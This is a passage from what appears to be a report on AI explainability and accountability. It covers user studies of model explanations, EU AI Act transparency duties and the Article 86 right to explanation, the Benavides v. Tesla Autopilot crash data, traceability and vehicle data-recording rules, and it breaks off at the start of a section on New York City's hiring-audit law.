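People who can predict a model's output can still fail to notice when it is wrong. For example, a loan officer who can predict that a model will give an applicant 600 points may not notice that the applicant deserves 700.

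Self-report is the easiest measure to collect, and *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) notes that much of the literature relies on questionnaires about satisfaction. But people tend to overrate how well they understand things, such as a bicycle or a zip, until someone asks them for a detailed explanation. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Michael Chromik and colleagues studied it in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021). According to the summary in *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), participants who had seen understandable explanations felt that they understood the model but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases. The user survey in the European assessment list would have counted these participants as successes.

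### Clear models and missed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a model that computed a weighted sum of either two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants could see the weights and others saw only the resulting price. The researchers chose the apartments so that the two-input and eight-input versions predicted the same rounded price in almost every case, so any difference in behaviour came from how they presented the model.

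Participants who saw the two weights of the smaller model were the best at predicting its output. Those who saw all eight weights were the worst, behind even those who saw none. Seeing the smaller model's weights did not make people follow it more closely when it was right, although on average they would have estimated prices better by accepting its predictions.

Seeing the weights also made people worse at catching a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. Participants who could see this weight corrected the price less than those who couldn't.

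The researchers suspected that the weights were distracting people from the apartment. In the final experiment, they told some participants that the apartment was unusual, and the harm from seeing the weights almost disappeared. In another experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who could see the weights then corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments.

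The participants were laypeople with little at stake, and a professional valuer who had used the model for a year might gain more from seeing the weights. But the experiments disprove the common assumption that anyone who can see how a model works is better able to notice when it fails. They also show that people's ability to predict a model can improve while their ability to catch its errors declines.

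### Which explanations help people predict

*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) compared transparent explanations, which show the algorithm's mechanism, with Shapley shares and counterfactuals. These resemble the three answers our loan applicant might get in the first section, and the preliminary results were much as we would expect from the arithmetic there. People generalised to new cases far better from the transparent explanation than from either post-hoc method. Counterfactuals helped them choose an effective action but did not significantly improve their understanding. Shapley shares improved understanding but also made people think they knew how to change the outcome when they didn't.

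Counterfactuals may help more if they give a range instead of a single value. Our applicant might hear that any income of 47 thousand euros or more would be enough, instead of hearing only about an income of exactly 47 thousand. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested both formats, and only ranges significantly improved people's understanding compared with no explanation. Earlier studies of single values had mixed results. A lender could easily switch to ranges, because it can find them by running the model on a few more incomes.

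Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested how much a reader's understanding depends on the explanation being right. The 200 participants, all with a university degree, looked at jagged curves and predicted whether an AI would put each curve in class A or class B. The answer depended on one short stretch of the curve, which contained a peak for class A and a valley for class B. The explanation was a coloured overlay highlighting this stretch. For some groups, the researchers shifted the overlay so that it only partly covered the stretch. They had built the curves and used no real AI, so they knew exactly how correct each explanation was. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants made 20 predictions without feedback. Random guessing would get half of these right.

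| Overlap with the true stretch | Correct predictions | Participants who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Faithfulness clearly mattered, although the difference between 100% and 85% could be chance. When the overlap was 70% or less, hardly anyone learned much. Even with perfectly faithful explanations, only 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, and many others did no better than guessing. Only 12 of those 23 could say that the AI was looking at peaks and valleys. The other 11 had learned to predict the AI without learning its rule, or perhaps couldn't put the rule into words.

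Self-reports again failed to measure understanding. With a perfect explanation, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With an overlap of 55%, 37% still agreed, although the group's predictions were barely better than coin tosses. Every group received an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a bad explanation is worse than none. Real models are more complicated than one peak or valley, which suggests that readers would find them harder to understand.

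*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of other user studies, whose results on trust, understanding and performance were often inconsistent. Such inconsistency would be expected if the effect of an explanation depends on its format, the task and the reader, as it does in the experiments above.

### The case for explanation methods

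*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes tests of attribution methods in three realistic situations. The methods helped people detect bias in a model and helped in a task with pictures of leaves, but they did not help with ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. In the tasks where attribution helped, some methods with top faithfulness scores were among the least useful. Either those scores measure faithfulness badly or people need more than an attribution map provides. They may need to know what features the model detected, since a map shows only which parts of the image influenced its output.

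An imperfect explanation method can still be very useful to developers. Suppose a map suggests that a network bases its diagnoses on a watermark in the corner of the X-ray. A developer can cover the watermark and run the network again. If the diagnosis changes, the developer has found a serious fault, regardless of how reliable the map is in general. If not, they have lost only a few minutes. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* similarly treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of checking a model.

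A refused applicant is in a much weaker position than a developer, because they get one explanation and can't run the model. A false lead that takes a developer a few minutes to rule out could keep the applicant waiting two years at the same address. The experiments with developers' tasks therefore don't justify sending the same output to customers. What Freiesleben and colleagues call what-if access would help applicants by letting them try a limited number of changes on the model.

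### What the evidence supports in law

Counterfactuals work best for explaining a decision to the person concerned. A lender can check one by running the model, so it has no excuse for giving a false one. A counterfactual can show an applicant what would have changed the result, as the Court of Justice suggested, and it can prove that a forbidden characteristic made the difference. But it is weak evidence that the lender misjudged the applicant, and it reveals little about how the model treats anyone else.

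Attribution methods can help a lender draft the reasons for an American refusal letter, but they can't establish that those reasons are correct. The lender should choose the comparison in advance, then change each factor it wants to list and rerun the model. If the refusal depends on low income and high debt together, the letter should say so, because listing them as separate reasons hides that improving either one would be enough. Without such checks, an attribution at most indicates where to investigate. One of the legal experts State and colleagues consulted made a similar point about SHAP, saying that customers would "know where to further inquire".

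A company should not be able to use an attribution to prove that its model does not discriminate. Even if SHAP gives an applicant's sex an attribution of zero, the model may still treat men and women differently. An auditor would learn more by changing the sex in a thousand applications and counting how many decisions change, and by comparing the refusal rates of men and women in case the model infers sex from other inputs.

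Laws that rely on a human reviewer also need more than an explanation. Colorado's new statute requires that the reviewer have enough information to understand the principal factors behind an output. The apartment experiments suggest that this information could even distract a reviewer from an obvious mistake. Flagging unusual cases and having reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the score would probably help more.

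A regulator that tests understanding by asking readers to predict new decisions should not expect everyone to pass. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, all the participants had been to university, yet fewer than half did well with a perfect explanation of a very simple rule.

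## The EU AI Act: instructions, logs and an explanation for affected people

The EU's AI Act of 2024, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets binding transparency duties for high-risk AI systems. Many of these systems serve purposes listed in Annex III, such as filtering job applications, scoring borrowers, grading students or deciding who gets welfare benefits. The Act also gives affected people a right to an explanation, which matters most where other EU law leaves a gap. Borrowers can turn to the Consumer Credit Directive, and people whom a system rejects without human involvement can turn to the GDPR. A job applicant may have neither option if a recruiter looks at the system's score and then rejects them.

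### Different words for different recipients

Recital 27 repeats the principles of the expert group's 2019 guidelines, but not the exception for black boxes. It defines transparency as developing and using AI in a way that allows "appropriate traceability and explainability". A recital creates no duties, though, and the binding articles give each recipient something different.

| Recipient | What they get | Operative words | Who supplies it |
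|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | A usable system with instructions (Article 13) | "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" | Provider |
| Employee who oversees the system | A system they can supervise (Article 14) | "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" | Provider, while the deployer picks competent staff |
| Authorities | Technical documentation (Article 11) | Information for assessing compliance | Provider |
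| Provider and deployer | Logs (Article 12) | "automatic recording of events" | The system itself |
| Affected person | An explanation on request (Article 86) | "clear and meaningful explanations" | Deployer |

The Act does not define "interpret", "understand" or "explanation". "Interpret" is the vaguest of the three. Suppose a hiring system gives a candidate 58 out of 100. In a weak sense, a recruiter can interpret this score if they know that it estimates how well the candidate fits the job and is often wrong by ten points. In a stronger sense, they would also need to know why this candidate got 58 rather than 80.

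The instructions for use mostly serve the weak sense. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, they must state the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances that may lead to risks and, when appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. The provider must describe the system's ability to supply "information that is relevant to explain its output" only "where applicable", so a provider whose system has no such ability could argue that it has nothing to describe. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, recommends explainability techniques to meet several points of Article 13. A provider that uses SHAP for this should at least tell deployers which reference it used.

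Article 14 comes closer to treating understanding as an ability. The people who oversee a system must be able to notice anomalies, interpret outputs correctly, avoid relying on the system automatically, and override it. They have to understand the system's capacities and limits, but they don't have to understand the reason for each output. A recruiter who knows that the system handles foreign qualifications badly may meet this requirement without being able to explain individual scores.

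In July 2026 legislators weakened a related duty in Article 4, which had required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Providers and deployers now have to support the development of this knowledge, but need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". An employer can therefore meet Article 4 by running a course, even if some of the recruiters learn nothing from it. It must still assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

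### Which inputs drove the output

No article requires the provider to say which inputs drove a particular output. The technical documentation comes closest, since it must cover the system's general logic and the relevance of its different parameters. But it describes the model as a whole, and the provider writes it for the authorities. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* notes that providers must also register high-risk systems in a public database. The entry is less detailed than the documentation and includes a short description of the system's inputs and operating logic. A rejected applicant could learn from it that the system considers gaps in employment, but not whether a gap counted against her.

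The logs might not fill this gap. Article 12 requires a system to record events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the product after its sale, and monitor its operation in use. It lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the log must include the input data that led to a match. The provider of a hiring system has to work out which events are relevant, and might log errors and software updates but not the system's input and output for each candidate.

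A better log still wouldn't contain the reasons for a candidate's score, but the provider could use it to look for them by rerunning the model on altered inputs. The provider would need a working copy of the version that scored the candidate, and Article 12 doesn't expressly require anyone to keep old versions running.

Authorities can demand more than applicants can. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for AI, may order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems" and to retain data it needs. This power covers only some systems, mainly those a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those within very large online platforms. National authorities supervise most hiring tools. Hiring tools don't need an independent examination before they go on sale, because only biometric systems may need one among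 those listed in Annex III. The Act makes hiring tools auditable in the sense that an authority can ask for the documents, but it doesn't ensure that anyone audits them.

### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a logistics company in Vienna needs a shift supervisor and uses a software vendor's hiring platform. The platform sends each CV to a language model hosted by another company. This model turns the CV into a list of jobs, dates and qualifications, and the vendor's own model converts the list into a score. A recruiter sees the scores of all 400 applicants, skims the applications and invites five people.

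One applicant led a warehouse team for four years, but the language model missed that job because her CV has an unusual layout. The scoring model treated those years as a gap and gave her 58 points instead of the 81 she would have scored with the job included, and the recruiter rejected her.

The logistics company is the deployer, so it must give her the explanation. Under Article 26(11), it must also tell her that it uses a high-risk system to help it decide, since she would otherwise be unlikely to know to ask. She can then ask the company to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

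The company can describe the system's role in the decision without anyone's help. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a study of Article 86 for the Austrian social affairs ministry, would have the company explain when the system was used, what it was for, how much freedom the recruiter had to depart from the score, and how the recruiter used that freedom in this case.

The main elements of the decision are harder to explain. The recruiter may honestly answer that the applicant had too little experience leading people. The applicant would probably conclude that her four years weren't enough and apply for more junior jobs. To find the real cause, somebody has to compare her CV with the list the language model made from it, which is in the vendor's system if it still exists.

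Jankov and Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (published by the privacy association IAPP in November 2026) describes this as a general problem. The organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence, because the decision comes from a chain of models, data sources, business rules and people controlled by different firms. Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, prompt, thresholds or later processing that shaped a particular result. In our example, such a log would contain the CV and the 58 points but not the faulty list. Hosted models also change. If the host replaced the language model in May, the new model might read the CV correctly in a June test, and the vendor would find nothing wrong.

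The Act supports only part of this chain. Article 25(4) requires the vendor and the firms that supply its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply with the Act. Since July 2026 the Act has also provided for fines for breaching this duty. (A later section covers the separate duties of the company behind the language model.) But the agreement doesn't protect the employer. The Act entitles the logistics company to instructions for use, which describe the platform in general, but not to an answer about one candidate. A large employer can insist on such answers in its contract, but a small one will probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

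Logs may also be deleted before an affected person asks for an explanation. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law requires something different. Article 86 sets no deadline for requesting an explanation, so an applicant who learns of her right after eight months may still be owed one that nobody can reconstruct.

The GDPR gives her a better way to get the list. She can request her personal data whether or not a human made the decision, and a vendor that processes data on an employer's behalf must help the employer respond. Anyone comparing the list with her CV would quickly notice the missing job. An input attribution could also have exposed the mistake. If the platform had reported that a four-year gap lowered her score by 23 points, she could have replied that she had no gap.

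The duties become less clear if the logistics company hires a recruitment agency that runs the platform and sends it five names. Each firm could then say the other is responsible, as in CK's case. Hospes and colleagues think a person affected by a credit score can probably use Article 86 against the agency that calculates it, because the score can count as a preliminary decision. The same reasoning seems to apply to a shortlist, since nobody at the logistics company will see the other 395 applications.

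### What counts as an explanation under Article 86

On the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system in Annex III. The decision must have legal effects or a similarly significant effect, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Several groups of people get nothing:

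- Systems that serve as safety components of critical infrastructure, such as the electricity grid, fall outside the right, although they are in Annex III.
- A system in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. This exemption is never available for systems that profile people, so our hiring platform can't use it.
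- Other EU law, or national law that complies with it, may make exceptions.
- The right applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide it.

Article 86 covers decisions made "on the basis of" a system's output. Under recital 171, the decision must be based "mainly" on that output, and some commentators conclude that the article leaves out decisions that a system only helps to prepare. Hospes and colleagues prefer the article's wording to the recital's and include any decision that the output significantly influenced, even if a person made it. Their reading fits the article's purpose better, because under the stricter one our logistics company could avoid the duty to explain by pointing out that its recruiter also skimmed the CVs.

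The more important dispute is about the "main elements of the decision taken". The European Parliament had wanted deployers to disclose the main parameters of the decision "and the related input data", but the final text contains neither phrase. Hospes and colleagues report that the legal scholar Philipp Hacker does not think the right generally covers which input features most influenced the output, although it may where those features are main elements of the decision. Hospes and colleagues disagree, arguing that people need to know the input data and how it affected the decision, because recital 171 calls for an explanation that lets people exercise their rights, and nobody can challenge discrimination without knowing which characteristics mattered.

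The deletion is a serious argument for the narrower view, because legislators considered a clear duty to disclose inputs and chose vaguer words. The text also requires an explanation of the decision, which differs from an explanation of the score. The recruiter's answer about leadership experience explains the decision but not the score. But if the recruiter rejected the applicant because of her score, the score was the main element of the decision, and telling her only that it was too low would give her nothing to contest. The Court of Justice rejected an answer of this kind in CK's case under the GDPR. A sensible compromise would make the duty grow with the score's influence, so that a recruiter who ignored the score could say so, while one who relied on it would have to find out what it was based on.

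Commentators also disagree about the overlap with the GDPR. An article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because of the older right in the GDPR. Hospes and colleagues believe that a person can use both rights, since the GDPR doesn't expressly require an account of the system's role and Article 86 also covers decisions that aren't fully automated. They admit that the drafting history supports the opposite view. Under Parliament's version, the new right expressly applied regardless of the GDPR, but the final version makes it subsidiary.

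The first request for a ruling on Article 86 came from a dispute over phone bills. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that a Bulgarian customer refused to pay and argued that the operator's automatic calculation of fees fell under the article. In November 2024 the Sofia District Court sent the Court of Justice 17 questions. Calculating phone bills does not obviously fit any purpose in Annex III, so this was an unpromising test case. The same court asked again in July 2025 in a case between the same parties. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026), the Court of Justice dismissed this later request as manifestly inadmissible because it contained too little information.

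### Consumer groups and companies

BEUC, which represents more than 40 national consumer organisations, wants the EU to settle such questions through guidelines. Its January 2026 position paper, *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making*, proposes that an explanation should include the system's purpose, the specific personal data and other inputs it used, and how these led to the outcome. Deployers should explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. If they think they owe no explanation, they should have to give reasons for refusing within a short, fixed time. A person who suspects a violation after reading the explanation could complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85.

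This combination of explanation and complaint makes sense, because an authority can demand documents that an applicant can't. The 2026 amendments also let bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority. Our applicant needs to know enough to get someone with access to the records to investigate whether the platform misreads CVs, but she doesn't need to prove that it does.

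However, BEUC asks too much when it expects the explanation to reveal whether the system used biased data or lacked proper validation. The logistics company didn't train the model, has probably never seen the validation data, and would have to volunteer evidence against itself. An auditor is much better placed to check for these problems.

Companies have reasons to want a narrower right. Hospes and colleagues note that a detailed explanation may reveal trade secrets and help competitors copy an algorithm, and that the results of machine learning are hard to explain at all. They reply that, given the judgment in CK's case, a company probably can't refuse every explanation on grounds of secrecy, and that an incomplete explanation can still be useful. Both replies are convincing, but neither addresses the amount of work involved in BEUC's proposal to explain decisions unasked. The logistics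 company would have to provide 395 explanations for one vacancy. It would almost certainly generate them automatically, perhaps with LIME or SHAP, and few people would check whether they were right. A short notice to everyone about the right, followed by a carefully researched answer to the few who ask, would probably help applicants more.

The Commission has not provided the guidelines BEUC wants. Article 96, as amended, requires it to issue guidance on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, but doesn't mention Article 86. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), an overview from a privacy think tank, lists guidance that the Commission has published, drafted or is still due to publish, and none of it is about the right to an explanation. The draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk will indirectly affect who can use the right, because it is limited to people whose cases involve those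 systems.

### A right that applies before the duties behind it

Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force and postponed them. Legislators justified the delay by citing late technical standards, missing national authorities and a heavier burden on companies than expected.

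The amended Article 113 postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. These sections contain the duties on documentation, logs, instructions and oversight, as well as the employer's duty to tell applicants about the system. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the postponement doesn't mention, so it kept the general date of 2 August 2026. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026), supports this reading, noting that the Omnibus changes only the dates of obligations it specifically addresses.

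On paper, employers have had to give explanations since August 2026, sixteen months before vendors must give employers the instructions and logs they need to do so. The right to an explanation may have no practical effect until December 2027, and for many people until well after that. An employer can argue that no system in Annex III is legally high-risk yet, because the rule that classifies these systems as high-risk is among those postponed.

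The employer has a stronger argument under the amended Article 111(2). The Act applies to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts our logistics company from Article 86, even in 2029, as long as the vendor makes only minor changes to the platform. (Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.) Vendors that update their software every few weeks will have good reason to call each change minor.

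A court might reject this reading. In recital 39, legislators explained the grace period mainly as a way to let providers keep selling existing products without new requirements or certification. That purpose has little to do with whether an employer should answer a rejected applicant. Leaving Article 86 in force from August 2026 would also be odd if nobody could use it. But the text of Article 111(2) is clear enough that an applicant shouldn't rely on winning this argument. Until a court decides, she would do better to request her data under the GDPR and compare whatever the platform recorded with her CV.

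## A fatal Autopilot crash and the data the car recorded

The plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida, depended on company-controlled records, as does a rejected job applicant who wants to know what went wrong. The case is a good test of traceability because the car recorded the last seconds before the crash in detail, and the plaintiffs did not need to explain the neural networks that interpret its camera images.

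### The crash and the missing file

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that McGee dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit an SUV on the shoulder, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

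Within about three minutes of the crash, the car packed its camera video and other data into one file, which Tesla calls a collision snapshot, and sent it to the company, according to the trade site Electrek (2025). Tesla's server confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post report by Thadani and Siddiqui, describes this as Tesla's standard practice.

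It is less clear what happened to the copy on the server. Testimony from Tesla's Autopilot team suggested somebody had probably deleted it. According to a summary of a Law360 trial report, a Tesla manager said the data was probably deleted or moved by accident, but he didn't know how or why. Tesla later said in court that it had the data all along.

About two months after the crash, a police investigator took the car's Autopilot computer to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data onto a thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched the Autopilot computer on, but Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence against it. Switching the computer on can start software updates, which put deleted files at risk.

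By 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers were preparing for trial without the snapshot. In a last attempt to find it, they got the computer back from the police. They had already hired Alan Moore, an engineer who reconstructs accidents, and now brought in a hacker known as greentheonly to decode the contents. Tesla proposed switching the computer on to see what it held. The hacker refused and worked on a forensic copy instead. Within minutes he found the data marked for deletion and proof that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash.

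Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, but she made the company pay for the recovery.

### What the data settled

The hacker turned the data into an annotated video, which the jury saw. In it, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, and plans a path straight through the SUV. At 62 mph a car travels 91 feet per second, so these detections came roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. Hard braking from that speed takes about 160 feet on dry asphalt. If the car had braked fully when it detected the vehicle, it might just have stopped in time. If it had braked half a second later, it would still have hit the SUV, but more slowly.

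The two sides' accounts of the warnings differ, but they can both be true. Marquette University Law School's faculty blog post *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) reports that the car detected it was leaving the drivable area but neither alerted McGee nor braked. In its request for a new trial, Tesla (2025) counts one audible alert and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds. The warnings Tesla lists concerned McGee's hands, his attention and the cruise control, not the SUV.

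| Question | Answer | Where the answer came from |
|---|---|---|
| What did the car detect? | A vehicle at 170 feet, a pedestrian at 116 feet | Snapshot |
| What did the driver do? | He pressed the accelerator and held the wheel while feeling for his phone | Car's data and McGee's own admissions |
| Did the car warn him? | Yes, to hold the wheel and watch the road, but not about the SUV | Car's data |
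| Why did it not brake? | Emergency braking covered only vehicles ahead in the same lane, according to Tesla | Evidence about the design |
| Why did it not detect the SUV earlier? | Unknown | An answer might require an explanation of the network |

The snapshot could show that the car had detected the SUV and had not braked, but not why it had not braked. Tesla explained that its emergency braking responded only to the rear of a vehicle in the car's own lane, because also braking for objects beside the road would often make the car brake unnecessarily. The detections in the video came from what Tesla calls "shadow mode", software that gathers data for future features and cannot brake or steer. McGee was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control.

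This is Tesla's account, but an outside engineer could check it against the car's software and specifications without understanding what happens inside the network. If the account is right, the car failed to brake because people at Tesla had decided which detections could trigger the brakes.

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, after deliberating for less than a day, the jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. It ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages and about $43 million as its share of the compensatory damages ($42.3 million according to Tesla's filing).

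Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed. In July, 凤凰网科技 (2026), a Chinese technology news site, reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia had asked the federal appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. For Tesla's share, that limit would be about $127 million. The appeal was still pending then.

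### Whether liability needed an explanation of the network

The plaintiffs claimed that Tesla had designed the car badly because it let drivers use Autopilot on roads the system wasn't made for, checked whether they were holding the wheel but not whether they were looking at the road, and had emergency braking that didn't respond to hazards outside the lane. They also claimed that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

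Under Florida law, the tests are whether a product is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Neither test requires anyone to explain how a network turned an image into a detection. Tesla also based its defence on design, arguing that of more than 70 models with driver assistance in 2019, only one restricted the system to mapped roads, that only four cars monitored drivers with a camera, and that none of the top-rated cars it tested could have avoided this crash.

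The hardest causal question was whether McGee would have reached for his phone if Autopilot had been unavailable on that road. Nobody could answer it from the snapshot, or even from a perfect explanation of the network.

Tesla's lawyer said the video proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react, while the plaintiffs' lawyer said it proved that the car had failed to warn McGee. So the data narrowed the dispute to who should have prevented the crash, a suitable question for a jury. But the years when the data was missing may have influenced the jurors as much as the video did. This is partly why Tesla wants a new trial. It quotes the plaintiffs' expert, Mary Cummings, as telling the press that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up.

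An explanation of the network would matter more to the engineers who have to prevent the next crash than to a person suing over a late detection. If the cameras could have picked up the SUV at 300 feet, the engineers need to know why the network didn't detect it until later. The person suing usually only has to prove that the detection was late and that a reasonable design would have done better.

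### Kroll's wider meaning of traceability

The question about braking shows that traceability requires more than a log. The computer scientist Kroll (2018) argued in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that no system is wholly inscrutable, because people choose its purpose, design it, test it and decide that it is good enough to use. They must have had reasons for that decision, which others can examine even if nobody can follow the system's inner workings. Kroll therefore wants policymakers to demand a record of the assumptions and choices behind a system instead of an explanation for each output. Kroll calls it malpractice when a company has built a system carelessly and can't say why it is fit for use.

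Kroll's later paper, *Outlining Traceability* (2021), applies the idea to records. In it, traceability means establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, so that the mechanical record connects to human decisions. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes traceability as linking outcomes to design choices, data use and the people responsible. This goes beyond the AI Act's logging duty, which is to record events while a system runs.

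For the Florida crash, a full trace in Kroll's sense would lead from the detection at 170 feet to the rule that such detections could not trigger the brakes, then to the tests that supported the rule, and finally to whoever approved it. The plaintiffs had to piece together what they could of this from witnesses and documents over years of litigation, which few injured people could afford.

### What automated cars have to record

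UN Regulation 157 shows what regulators have considered worth recording. It covers automated lane keeping, where the car itself drives at up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. It does not cover systems like Autopilot, which leave the driver in charge and fall under a separate regulation, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). (UNECE is the UN commission that hosts these negotiations.)

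Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the car must store an entry whenever one of these things happens:

- the driver switches the system on or off, or overrides it by steering, braking or accelerating;
- the system asks the driver to take over, with the reason;
- the system begins or ends an emergency manoeuvre, or starts bringing the car to a safe stop because the driver hasn't responded;
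- the car detects a collision or a severe failure.

Each entry has a date and a time accurate to within one second, and the software version must be identifiable. The data must survive a crash and remain readable without the car's main power supply. Manufacturers must also protect the data against manipulation such as erasure. When the memory is full, the newest entries replace the oldest. National law determines who gets access to the data.

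The list doesn't include camera images, the objects the system detected or the path it planned. Under the regulation, the recorder's purpose is to determine how the system and the driver interacted. According to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, a UN working party agreed that people may use the data to establish liability, but that this is not the main goal.

If McGee's car had recorded only what Regulation 157 requires, the log would have shown that he was pressing the accelerator and that no emergency manoeuvre began, which supports Tesla's case. It would have omitted the plaintiffs' best evidence, that the car detected the SUV and a pedestrian. A one-second timing error would also have shifted the apparent location of each event by up to 91 feet. Such a log can protect a driver when the system was in control, but it is a poor record of what the system did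 wrong.

Newer rules go further. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that UNECE's vehicle forum adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems in June 2026. In April, its recording experts had agreed to require images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Seven seconds would have covered the last 640 feet of McGee's drive. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) reports parts suppliers' objection that excessive recording duties would raise storage costs and complicate vehicles. The objection is fair if every journey must be stored, but much weaker when the requirement covers only fourteen seconds around a crash.

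### When records can stand in for an explanation

Records can replace an explanation only if they exist, are complete, are protected from alteration and reach the injured person. Tesla's car did well on the first two conditions. The company had designed it to record far more than Regulation 157 would have required, including what the system detected and what the driver did.

The car automatically marked its own copy of the snapshot for deletion, and anyone who switched the computer on could have destroyed what was left. Protecting the recorder inside the car would solve only part of this problem, because the manufacturer also has to preserve the copy on its server.

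The data reached the plaintiffs more than five years after the crash, and only because the police had kept the computer and a skilled outsider could read it. The hacker told the Washington Post that Tesla has since tightened access and that he couldn't extract the data after a similar crash today. Tesla had to pay for the recovery, but that is a small expense in a case worth hundreds of millions. A better rule would require the manufacturer to give injured people a copy of the data within weeks. If it couldn't, the court could presume that the missing data would have supported their case.

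One objection is that even a perfect record of an inscrutable process is still inscrutable. Tesla could store every image and every weight, replay the crash repeatedly and still not know why the network detected the SUV when it did. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) makes the related point that, in software engineering, records can show how steps relate to each other but don't settle whether a step was justified.

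Kroll proposes examining a system's design and testing instead of its mechanism. This works well for the crash because everyone agrees that a car should not drive into a parked SUV, so the jurors could compare the record with what should have happened. A refused loan is harder to judge this way because nobody can observe what the score should have been.

The lender's design records would help a little. Kroll gives the example of a credit model that judges borrowers by their clothes. Clothes might correlate with income, but a proper review should reject them as a criterion. Similarly, our applicant could ask why the lender counts years at an address and whether it ever tested that choice. But they still wouldn't know whether their two years at the address, their income or the missed payment had led to the refusal.

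## New York City's hiring law: published audits without explanations

New York City requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of certain hiring software and publish the results, but it doesn't require them to tell rejected applicants why the software rated them poorly. The city council passed the law in November 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since 5 July 2023. An audit covers thousands of decisions, whereas the crash data from Florida concerned a single event, so an audit can reveal patterns that nobody would notice in one case.

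### Which tools the law covers and what employers must publish

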